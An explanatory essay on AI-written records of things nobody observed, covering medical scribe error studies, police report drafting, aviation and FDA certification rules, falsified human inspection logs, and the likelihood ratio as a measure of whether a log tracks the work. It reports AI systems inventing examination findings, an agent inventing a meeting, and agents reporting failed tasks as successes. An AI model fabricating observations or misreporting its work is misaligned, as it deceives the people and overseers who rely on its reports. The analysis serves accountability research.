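The University of California, Davis, tested a scribe in ordinary clinics in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues published the results in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* in April 2026, when the tested system was well over a year old. The 31 physicians who volunteered produced 7,545 notes with the scribe and rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits.

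The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems.

The survey defined a hallucination as "inaccurate, undiscussed" information that the AI had made up. If a scribe wrote "lungs clear" without any basis and the lungs were clear, the physician had no hallucination to report. The 11.5% therefore leaves out every unsupported claim that happened to be true. The physicians may also have missed some false claims, since they typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and took 38 seconds to fill in the survey.

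The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for a separate set of 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unedited, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% to 69% across physicians.

Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited, since a good draft needs no changes. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error. Physicians presumably correct the serious errors they notice, which would lower that figure. But they can also fix a typo and miss a wrong diagnosis, so the share of edited notes is a poor measure of how many serious errors remain.

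In the Australian trial, run at Gold Coast Hospital in 2024, 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations, including invented weights and blood pressures. One doctor found an unfamiliar passage in a draft, could not remember whether the events in it had happened, and resorted to "just trusting what it wrote down". A doctor who reviews a draft at the end of the day checks it against memory, which is weakest for routine findings, and those are also the findings a scribe can most easily guess.

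Memon and colleagues also report that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's output without changes. This figure is an average word-overlap score for 21 pairs of drafts and final notes, so it doesn't mean that 58% of notes were accepted unedited.

### Tests on staged visits

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested scribes before approving them for health-care providers. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the notes. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval:

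- nine had invented information or treatment suggestions;
- twelve had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed;
- seventeen had missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

One invented entry was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Such an entry could discourage further checks, just as an invented all-clear for a missing X-ray could.

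These products passed anyway, in an evaluation where accuracy accounted for only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario. A vendor could have won approval with an accuracy score of zero. The results may also overstate the products' accuracy, because vendors generated their notes offline and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note.

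Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, responded that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The audit found that Ontario's doctors had guidelines to review the notes, but that the software was not required to make them confirm they had done so.

The Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians write notes from the same audio recordings of five staged medical visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a visit about back pain, where The Hospitalist reports average scores of 43.8 out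 of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the AI tools.

The clinicians in this study had not seen the patients either, so their advantage must have come from how they listened, chose what to include, and wrote. A better model could presumably close that gap, but it would still lack any examination findings that nobody said aloud, as would a human working from audio. The study tested unedited drafts, but Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted by The Hospitalist, pointed out that the edited note goes into the patient's chart.

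### Why published error rates disagree

Published hallucination rates for AI-written clinical text range from under 2% to over 40%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count and how they count it.

| Source | What the figure counts | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Drafts with a hallucination | The physician who held the visit | 11.5% |
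| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any confirmed error | AI models comparing note and transcript | 31.3% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Products that invented something in two notes | Medical professionals | 45% |
| Memon and colleagues | Surveyed staff who had noticed a hallucination | The staff themselves | 47% |

The choice of unit alone can turn a small number into a large one. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, lists one study that found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and another that found them in 42% of cases. The lower figure is a share of sentences and the higher one a share of whole summaries. If a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. (Errors tend to cluster in bad notes, so the real share would be lower.)

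Reviewers also differ in what they count as an error. Fox and colleagues had AI models review suspected errors in 115 notes under different instructions. When they told one model to reject any suspected error if it could reasonably defend the note, 27.8% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. When they asked the same model which errors a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5%. Under the strict instruction, another company's model flagged 54.8% of the notes.

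Two clinicians, working on separate samples, upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Their review does not settle which standard was right, because the strict one may miss many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

Researchers also disagree about whether inferred claims count as supported. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes accepting a claim if it is a "medically reasonable inference" that a trained clinician would draw. According to Fox and colleagues, this cut the flagged rate on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. The rule makes sense for a diagnosis that follows from the symptoms. It is riskier for examination findings, because "lungs clear" can be a reasonable inference about a patient with a mild cough even if nobody has listened. The rule still excludes any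 procedure or test that nobody mentioned, so it would probably catch an examination invented for a telephone call, but it might well allow an invented result for the silent stethoscope examination.

For unobserved claims, the most important difference between judges is whether they have the transcript or were present at the visit. A judge with the transcript can check whether anything said at the visit supports "lungs clear", while the doctor who was there may know whether it is true. A hospital that wants to know how far it can rely on its examination records needs both the rate of unsupported claims and the rate of false ones.

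### What doctors recorded before AI scribes

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors recorded examinations that observers could not confirm. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which trained observers followed nine resident physicians through 180 emergency department visits. The physicians believed the study was about how they spent their time. The observers noted which parts of the body each physician examined, and the researchers compared these notes with the medical record.

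They counted only entries that implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. The observers had seen the examination for 760 of the 1,429 such entries (53.2%). Human scribes helped with about half of the visits, and the share of entries confirmed was almost the same with a scribe (53.6%) as without one (52.8%).

The unconfirmed entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Berdahl and colleagues point to software that fills in standard text automatically and to US billing rules that rewarded long notes.

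Some "unconfirmed" examinations may have taken place. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick look at the throat, and physicians sometimes saw patients when no observer was there. The sample was also small and came from a single training programme. Three of the original twelve physicians withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose, and their records may have been worse.

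The 47% of entries that were unconfirmed and the 11.5% from UC Davis measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI scribes write more truthful notes. Berdahl and colleagues checked whether an examination took place, while the UC Davis physicians looked for false statements. Most unconfirmed entries about healthy ears were probably true, since most people's ears are healthy. For a fair comparison, similar observers would need to watch visits where doctors use AI scribes and check the final notes.

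AI scribes could make unsupported examination findings more or less common in clinical notes. A scribe that recorded only what people said would remove the automatic text about ears that nobody had looked at. But models trained on existing notes may learn that a complete note includes a normal ear examination. A doctor who leaves standard text in place knows whether they looked in the patient's ears, whereas a scribe has no information about the examination unless somebody mentions it.

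The baseline also complicates research that treats the clinician's note as the correct answer. Hossain and colleagues assume that therapists based the 475 unsupported claims on observation, measurement, the chart or their own judgement. That is probably true of most of them, but a transcript cannot rule out that some were standard text.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes draft police reports from body-camera audio. The drafts contain bracketed blanks for details the recording did not supply, and the officer has to fill these in before submitting the report. This handles missing information better than an empty heading does, because the gap is obvious and the person filling it was at the scene. But the software can leave a blank only where it detects that something is missing, so if the recording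 appears to supply a detail, the officer gets a finished sentence instead.

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received an AI-generated draft report in which an officer turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the police explained that the body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Sergeant Rick Keel said this taught the department "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports", according to Futurism.

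The accounts agree that a film's soundtrack got into a police report, but other details are less certain. Futurism and OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) both name Draft One as the software. But according to an account in the AI Incident Database, Heber City was testing two programs at the time, Draft One and a competitor called Code Four. That account also quotes a speaker named Sever, who recalled a report with a frog and a magic book and blamed a Harry Potter film.

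In this case the microphone accurately picked up talk of a frog, but the software did not recognize that the voices came from a screen. The officer could easily spot this error, but a crime drama in the background might have added a threat or a mention of a gun, which would look normal in a police report. To catch that, an officer reviewing the draft days later would have to remember who had said what.

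Police reports written from speech can also miss silent events. A microphone won't reliably pick up a suspect reaching into a pocket, so the officer has to add that detail. It may be the most important detail in the report, and it rests on the officer's memory alone unless the video also shows it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Axon's Draft One in 2025 for not keeping the original draft. Once an officer has submitted the report, nobody can tell which sentences the software wrote and which the officer added or corrected. An Axon product manager had publicly defended the design, saying that stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police departments and prosecutors. Axon also says that officers must review every report and take responsibility for it. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first AI draft for as long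 as they keep the report.

Storing drafts would also make it possible to measure how people review them. The editing figures from UC Davis exist only because the vendor could compare each draft with the final note. Where police departments discard the drafts, nobody can calculate how often officers submit them unchanged or delete something because it never happened.

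## What a certification adds to a record

Axon expects the police officer who submits a Draft One report to take responsibility for all of it, including the sentences the software wrote. The officer's approval lets a prosecutor build a case on the report and a defence lawyer question the officer about it under oath, even though the approval adds no detail about the incident.

Certification lets someone rely on a record without observing what it describes. A food inspector can accept a café owner's signed temperature sheet without monitoring the refrigerator for a month, because the owner presumably had some basis for each figure and would have something to lose by inventing one.

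### The signature on an aircraft repair

US aviation rules define exactly what a mechanic's signature covers. Section 43.9 of Title 14, reproduced in eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, requires anyone who maintains, rebuilds or alters an aircraft or one of its parts to make an entry in its maintenance record. The entry must contain:

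- a description of the work;
- the completion date;
- the name of the person who did the work, if someone else approves it;
- if the work was satisfactory, the approver's signature, certificate number and kind of certificate.

An aircraft mechanic's certificate is a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend or revoke it. The mechanic's signature approves the aircraft's return to service, but "only for the work performed". A mechanic who signs for new brake pads vouches for that job, not for the engine. The pilot can then fly without removing a wheel to check the brake pads.

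The rule requires a signature only when the work is satisfactory, so an unsigned entry is a warning. A parallel rule for inspections, eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections*, requires the person "approving or disapproving" the aircraft's return to service to make the entry. A failed inspection therefore also leaves a record, which would be impossible in a log with room only for "OK".

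An agent could draft the description of the work from a work order. If it wrote "brake pads replaced", the mechanic who fitted them could confirm this from memory and sign. But someone else may sign instead. *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) has separate sections on who may perform maintenance and who may approve an aircraft for return to service. If an approver relied on the agent's description without looking at the brakes or asking the mechanic, the signature would look the same. The entry also includes the mechanic's name, so an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

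### Five tests for a manufacturing record

Drug manufacturers must also meet standards for the data behind a signature. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these standards in its guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the minimum legal standard for making drugs. Data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate, which the industry shortens to ALCOA. The guidance is not binding, but it cites binding regulations for each of the five criteria.

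Suppose a drug factory keeps ingredients in a refrigerator, and an agent writes the same entry in the factory's log as in the café example: "Refrigerator checked 08:00, 4 °C, OK". The table compares an entry based on the schedule with one copied from a networked thermometer.

| Criterion | Based on the schedule | Copied from a thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The agent wrote the entry, but nobody took a reading | Leads back to an identified instrument |
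| Legible | Yes | Yes |
| Contemporaneous | Gives the time when the check was due | Gives the time of the reading |
| Original or a true copy | There is no reading to copy | Yes, if the figure and its context match the instrument's data |
| Accurate | Probably | Yes, if the thermometer works |

To make data attributable, FDA recommends keeping details such as the user ID of the person who ran a test and the ID of the instrument. If a log lists the agent's account in the user field, readers can tell who wrote the entry but not who ran the test. It is worse if the agent uses an employee's login, because the record then names a person who never took the reading.

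The regulations require people to document an activity "at the time of performance". An agent can write an entry at exactly 08:00 every day, while a busy worker may fill in the sheet at the end of a shift, but the agent's entry does not meet this requirement if nobody made the check. An audit trail, the time-stamped history that manufacturing software keeps of each record, would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly show that the agent created the entry at 08:00.

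The requirement for an original is much harder to satisfy by guessing. If there was no thermometer, the figure of 4 °C first appears in the log, and a reviewer who asks for its source will find none. This check exposes a guess even if the figure is correct. Entries that are right 98% of the time can still fail as records, because most of these criteria concern how the data arose. Legibility no longer helps a reviewer much. A scrawled or half-finished sheet used to be a sign of careless work, but an agent's entries are always neat.

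### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

FDA has already applied its rules to a company that used AI agents. In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, describes how the company used agents to create drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. When inspectors pointed out that the company had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing its products, the company replied that it didn't know validation was required because the agent had never mentioned it.

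FDA cited Purolea for failing to review the AI-written documents and named no specific error in them. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit, the department that approves or rejects drugs, must review and clear any output from an AI agent that helps with manufacturing compliance.

The letter attracted attention because of AI, though it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention it, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). An attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, did not think the letter meant the agency opposed AI. Purolea also had more basic problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company released products without testing them for microbes.

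The case is also only indirect evidence on claims about unobserved events. A master production record gives the instructions for making a drug, while a batch record describes what happened when somebody made it. Purolea used AI for the master records. A knowledgeable reviewer could check those against the regulations from a desk, but could not confirm from there a batch record's statement that a worker had cleaned a mixing tank on a given day.

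Two other findings in the letter concern physical facts more directly. FDA objected that Purolea had no scientific evidence that its batches were free of microbial contamination, though it did not say that any batch was contaminated. The agency also faulted the company for relying on certificates of analysis, in which suppliers vouch for the quality of their ingredients, without confirming at suitable intervals that the suppliers' tests were reliable. A certificate can save its reader from repeating every test, but someone still has to check whether the issuer's certificates are reliable.

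### The European draft on AI in manufacturing

The European Union may go further than FDA. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. *Annex 22* would keep generative AI and large language models out of "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A temperature log for drug ingredients would presumably count as critical. Manufacturers could use such models for less critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

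The draft bases this exclusion on unpredictability, because a language model may give different outputs for identical inputs. Lack of observation is a separate problem. A program that writes "4 °C" every morning without reading a thermometer is perfectly predictable, but it would still fail the draft's testing rules. Those rules require test data to cover rare variations as well as common ones, with labels that experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests might verify. A single test case with a warm refrigerator would reveal the error. The draft also suggests that a model with very low confidence might mark a case "undecided" instead of giving an unreliable answer.

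The final rules could be more permissive. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says in *Good manufacturing practice*, its page for a workshop scheduled for 30 June and 1 July 2026, that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether any critical decisions would remain unsafe under every combination of guardrails and oversight. Certifying an unmeasured temperature seems likely to be one such decision, because guardrails cannot supply the missing reading.

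EMA said in February 2026 that the draft annex had drawn about 1,300 comments. The annex was still not final when Pharmaceutical Online published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the agency is due to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

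The draft treats human review as a process that can fail. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and consistency. Pharmaceutical Online describes a model that rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedure, at a packaging site. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", so it rated every deviation at the packaging site low or medium, when some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and the approval added very little evidence that it was correct. Reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

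### The argument against certifying the unobserved

These rules suggest a general argument that an agent should not certify a physical fact it cannot observe:

1. A certificate tells its reader that someone answerable has grounds for the statement.
2. Grounds for a physical fact must end in an observation.
3. The agent has no observation of the fact.
4. The agent is not answerable for the statement.

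If the first two claims are right, either of the other two is enough to rule out the agent's certificate, but all four need some qualification.

Someone can accept a penalty for being wrong without implying that they have evidence for what they say. A manufacturer that guarantees a refrigerator for five years promises to pay if it breaks, but cannot have observed whether it will. If a café made a similar promise about its milk, customers who became ill would receive compensation, but they would have no more information about whether the milk was safe to drink. A temperature certificate is supposed to provide that information, so a promise to pay cannot replace it.

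One might answer that a large enough penalty would make signers look for grounds by themselves. Suppose checking the refrigerator costs $1 in staff time and would always reveal a fault. If the refrigerator is unsafe on 2% of mornings and a false entry has a 10% chance of discovery, a signer who skips the check faces an expected penalty of:

0.02 × 0.10 × penalty

Skipping the check costs more than making it only if the penalty exceeds $500. If the rule instead penalises any entry without a source, true or false, and discovery is equally likely, the expected penalty is 0.10 × the penalty, so a penalty above $10 is enough. Discovery may also be easier, because an inspector can find that a source is missing long after someone has drunk the milk. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand evidence as well as truth, as FDA did with Purolea's untested batches.

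Drug makers do not test every tablet. They validate a process by collecting data showing that it consistently produces a good drug, then rely partly on that process for later batches. This is an inference, but it seems consistent with the claim that grounds must end in an observation, because it starts from observations of earlier batches and depends on records that the current batch followed the same process.

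By that standard, the café's agent also has some grounds. The past year's readings near 4 °C are observations, and they make a normal temperature today very likely. Whether they are enough depends on the certificate's wording. They can support "This refrigerator held 4 °C throughout the past year," but "Checked at 08:00 today" requires an observation from this morning, because the check is meant to catch the day when the usual pattern fails. The claim holds if "an observation" means one that can support the particular statement.

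Whether the agent has such an observation depends on its tools and messages, not on its being an AI. A working thermometer or a barista's report of the display would give it one, so the lack of an observation can't justify a ban on all certification by agents.

Answerability is harder for an agent to acquire. It has no licence to lose and no money of its own, and a court cannot imprison it. But its owner can answer for it. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises life sciences companies that they remain fully responsible for AI-generated output, including errors and omissions. FDA similarly regards human contractors as extensions of the manufacturer.

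A company can therefore be held responsible for a certificate when an agent can't be, at least where the law does not require an individual's signature. But accepting liability for a guess does not supply the missing observation. Under this argument, agents may still prepare certificates, provided the evidence traces back to someone or something that observed the stated fact. The same condition applies to human signers.

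### Signing on other people's word

Managers often sign for things they have not seen. A regional manager responsible for 40 cafés might sign a monthly statement that every refrigerator stayed below the legal temperature limit. If managers had to see each refrigerator's temperature display before signing, large organisations could certify very little.

The usual defence of this practice is that the manager relies on named observers. Each barista read the refrigerator's display, wrote down the figure and initialled it. Each knew the figure first-hand and could get into trouble for inventing one. The manager vouches for the system and for having looked at the entries. An inspector who doubts an entry can use the initials to find the person who took the reading.

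An agent that prepares the monthly statement can have the same support if several conditions hold:

- Every figure leads back to a named person who could see the display, or to an identified instrument.
- The person or instrument reported the thing stated, and not merely that all was good.
- The original report survives, with its time, where a reader can open it.
- Somebody occasionally tests whether the observers and instruments are reliable.
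- A person or company that can bear the penalty signs the statement.

A human manager should meet these conditions too, and many probably don't. A manager who signs without opening the logs has no better grounds for the statement than an agent that never received them. If the conditions are met, the agent's part in assembling the statement doesn't seem to make it less trustworthy, apart from the ordinary risk of copying errors.

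A manager who finds a blank in the log may telephone the café, and a blank that remains is at least visible. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, however, agents often worked around missing information without reporting it. An agent could therefore produce a statement that looks complete but contains figures that can't be traced to an observer or instrument. Software can reduce this risk by rejecting such figures, much as the aviation rule requires the entry to include the mechanic's name.

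### Inspectors who used AI on their own notes

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI in a way that comes close to meeting these conditions. The office inspects the department's hospitals and publishes the results. Its *Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA Philadelphia Healthcare System in Pennsylvania* (2026) describes a visit from 15 to 18 September 2025. Inspectors walked through parts of the facility and saw a dim parking garage where one light fixture had exposed wiring. In the security control centre, they found that many cameras did not work, which the chief of police confirmed.

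While preparing the report, the team used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed. Team members then compared the output with the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it. They cited the original sources, not the chatbot's text. The report names the six members of the inspection team.

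The inspectors used Copilot Chat to work through evidence that people had already collected. The chatbot had no access to the garage, but the inspectors did. If it had written that all the lights worked, someone could have checked that sentence against the notes, and the person who took the notes could have remembered that the garage was dark. Purolea, by contrast, used an agent's output as a guide to what the law required and had nobody check it.

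Comparing the chatbot's output with the notes can show that it is faithful to them, but not that the notes are right. It is also better at catching additions than omissions. If the notes mentioned an unsecured tank of liquid nitrogen once and the chatbot left it out, a reviewer who checked every sentence of the output might not notice unless someone also read all the notes. (The Philadelphia report does mention such a tank.) VA OIG published its findings almost a year after the visit, so memory would have been a weak backup by then. The hospital's director, who knew the building, provided a further check by reviewing a draft, and agreed with the recommendations. The report gives no count of the errors the team found in the chatbot's output, so it is evidence of a sensible procedure but not of how well the procedure works.

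The inspectors' procedure is also more demanding than telling users to be careful. In a separate review of the department's chat tools, VA OIG found that VA leaders compared Copilot Chat and a similar tool to search engines and emphasised individual users' responsibility, although staff could use the tools for work involving patient information. The department had classified its AI scribe, but not the chat tools, as "high-impact", a classification that triggered requirements for testing and human oversight. Making users responsible identifies someone to blame for a false statement, but it doesn't give them anything to check the statement against.

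### Certifying a fact and certifying a report

An agent without a thermometer can still certify something useful if it chooses a different statement. Suppose a barista named Elin sends it a message about the refrigerator. The agent could write either of these:

- "The refrigerator was at 4 °C at 07:50."
- "At 07:52 the agent received a message from Elin stating that the display showed 4 °C at 07:50."

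The sentence about the message describes an input the agent observed. It remains true even if Elin misread the display or never looked at it, and anyone with access to the message system can check it. The café's owner could accept liability for that sentence with little risk. By signing the sentence about the refrigerator, the owner would accept the risk that Elin was wrong.

The two statements also differ in who judges Elin's reliability. A person who certifies the temperature has already decided that her word is good enough, while one who certifies only her message leaves that decision to the inspector. An inspector who knows that she reports the same figure every morning might give it little weight.

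A certificate that a message was received cannot always replace a certificate that its contents are true. Before an aircraft returns to service after brake work, a qualified person has to decide that the evidence is good enough, approve the work and accept the consequences. If everyone in an organisation certifies only what others told them, every certificate can be accurate without anyone having vouched for the brakes.

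A summary of the log may also lose the distinction by shortening "Elin reported 4 °C" to "4 °C". A model can invent the receipt of a message as well as a temperature, as Claudius invented its meeting with security. The café's software can guard against both problems by attaching the stored message to the entry, so that the inspector reads Elin's words rather than the agent's account of them.

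## When records stop tracking the work

Attaching Elin's message to the log makes one figure traceable. An inspector reading a month of entries also wants to know whether the log would look any different if the staff had stopped checking the refrigerator. If it would look much the same, the log is decoupled, meaning its entries no longer vary with the work they describe. Most entries in a decoupled log may still be true, because the staff may be making nearly all of the checks, but the entries are not evidence that the checks are being made.

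### Where the term comes from

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why so many organisations keep rules and procedures that have little effect on daily work. They argued that organisations adopt them partly because laws, professions and public opinion expect it, and that having the expected structure helps an organisation attract support and survive, however efficient it is. But general rules often don't suit particular cases. A standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, and an organisation that held its staff to every rule would only publish "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

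Many organisations therefore let the work depart from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They hand the work to professionals, inspect it lightly and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in one of the paper's examples, try to ignore their cure rates. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and the staff sort out practical problems among themselves. Meyer and Rowan don't consider this fraudulent, and suggest it may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the rules don't fit the work. Inspection threatens the arrangement because it implies distrust, so it tends to become a ceremony. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies often go along with this.

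The paper presents a theory of an organisation's whole structure, without measurements. Records are a small part of that structure, but they can decouple from the work in the same way. For example, a café might start a temperature log because inspectors expect one, and the staff might fill it in whether or not they have looked at the refrigerator.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has made a related argument about auditing since the 1990s. In his "audit society", organisations rearrange themselves to be ready for audit, building control systems and reports that an auditor can examine. The auditor may then check the paperwork instead of the work. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power tries to explain why this persists despite decades of complaints. People who produce the reports often know how much the reports distort,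 but producing them repeatedly leads people to treat them as facts. Power does not think the effect is always bad, since a report can make something visible that an organisation would otherwise neglect. For example, staff at a café that had to keep a log might start discussing its refrigerator.

### How much a "done" entry is worth

The likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule also gives a measure of decoupling:

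ratio = P("done" if the check was made) / P("done" if the check was skipped)

At a ratio of 1, the entry tells the reader nothing. The higher the ratio, the more closely the log tracks the work.

Suppose the staff make 90% of the refrigerator checks, so a reader who hasn't opened the log can be 90% confident that any given check took place. In one log, the agent writes "done" for 98% of completed checks and 95% of skipped ones. The ratio of these rates is about 1.03, so reading "done" raises the reader's confidence only from 90% to 90.3%. In a second log, the agent writes "done" for 98% of completed checks but only 2% of skipped ones. The ratio is 49, and confidence rises to 99.8%. The table applies these hypothetical numbers to 1,000 mornings.

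| | Ratio of 1.03 | Ratio of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Check made, "done" | 882 | 882 |
| Check skipped, "done" | 95 | 2 |
| Check made, no entry | 18 | 18 |
| Check skipped, no entry | 5 | 98 |
| Mornings with an entry | 97.7% | 88.4% |
| Chance that a "done" is true | 90.3% | 99.8% |

An auditor who counted missing entries would prefer the worse log, because it has far fewer of them. A missing entry in that log is also weaker evidence of a skipped check. The chance that somebody skipped the check when an entry is missing is only 22%, compared with 84% in the other log.

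The difference matters most when the work changes. If the staff start skipping half the checks, the share of mornings marked "done" falls from 88.4% to 50% in the log with the higher ratio, and the owner will want to know why. In the other log it falls from 97.7% to 96.5%, which nobody would notice.

A log with a ratio of 1 can still be completely accurate, but only as long as the staff never miss a check.

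### Skipped rounds at nuclear plants

People were keeping logs that didn't track the work long before AI agents existed. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear power station in New Hampshire compared an auxiliary operator's log with the security department's computer record of the doors that key cards had opened. The operator's job included inspecting parts of the plant at regular intervals. He had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against some areas that, according to the door data, he had not entered.

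*Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice to the whole industry, describes what followed. A review team at Seabrook checked years of logs and found more discrepancies, some involving licensed operators. Random checks at the Millstone plant showed that several operators had logged rounds they had not completed, and the company began verifying the entries of every operator in that job. Oyster Creek found false entries the same way, by comparing door records with logged rounds. A similar check at a fourth plant, Haddam Neck, had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice.

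The notice also covers two technicians at the Vogtle plant who were testing part of the instrumentation that shuts the reactor down. According to the plant's owner, they did not follow the procedure properly and then invented the data they entered on the calibration sheet. Their invented data is the closest human equivalent of an agent's made-up "4 °C".

The NRC then had its inspectors look at plants across the country. Its *Verification of Plant Records* (1993) reports that about 30 sites had at least one mismatch between door data and logs. This count is not an error rate because, as the NRC points out, plants differed in how many areas had computerised doors and how many records they examined, and some looked much harder after finding a first discrepancy. Door data also can't show whether an operator who entered a room inspected anything there.

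The letter is more useful on why the logs no longer matched the work, since deliberate cheating was only part of the reason. Some operators thought their signature on the log sheet meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily them. When a shift required several rounds, operators tended to do the first carefully and the second much less carefully. At one plant, managers worked out that nobody could reasonably complete the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing. A log of completed rounds at that plant must have been wrong somewhere, but the error presumably wasn't apparent until someone compared the time the rounds required with the time allowed.

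### Track inspections in Boston

A more recent case concerns the Red Line, a Boston subway line run by the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA). Track inspectors recorded each inspection in an app on their work phones, and the app generated a report. Federal prosecutors say that for most of 2024 some of those reports were false. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former and Current MBTA Employees Charged for Conspiracies to Falsify Red Line*, published in July 2026, describes charges against seven people, five accused of conspiring to falsify inspection records and two of overtime fraud.

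According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, inspectors were in a yard with a break room and a garage at times when they had reported being out on the tracks, and some were repairing private cars. Two inspectors allegedly told others to enter longer durations so that senior officials wouldn't wonder why inspections took so little time. Inspectors also had to ride trains and report the train numbers, which some allegedly looked up online.

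The first charges in the case date from May 2025. According to court documents described by CBS News, surveillance video showed the accused elsewhere when they should have been inspecting track. *Former MBTA Track Inspector Pleads Guilty to Falsifying Red Line Inspection Reports* (McClallen, 2026) reported in October that one former inspector had since pleaded guilty. The claims against the other defendants are still allegations.

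If the allegations are right, the app did little to prevent false reports. A train number is good evidence of a ride only if it is hard to get without riding the train. Once inspectors could find train numbers on the internet, a report with a valid number was nearly as likely without a ride as with one, so the number added almost no evidence, though it made each report look better supported. Door records and surveillance video were better evidence because they did not depend on what inspectors chose to report.

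### What experiments show about agents

Several of the experiments on completion reports give enough data to roughly estimate the same ratio for agents. The table uses the share of failures that the agents reported as successes and assumes that they reported every real success, so each ratio is the highest the data allow. The last column applies that ratio to a reader who starts out 90% confident.

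| Test | Failures reported as successes | Highest possible ratio | Confidence after a report of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani's customer service agents, telecom | 3% | 33 | 99.7% |
| Advani's customer service agents, airline | 45% | 2.2 | 95% |
| AppWorld, runs where the agent recorded an outcome | 75.8% | 1.3 | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, swapping two objects with a simulated robot | 100% | 1 | 90% |

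The telecom agents' reports were nearly as informative as the better café log, but DeepSeek's reports on the swap contained no information. Whether an agent's reports track its work therefore depends heavily on the setting. All four results come from software or a simulation, mostly with models that are now old.

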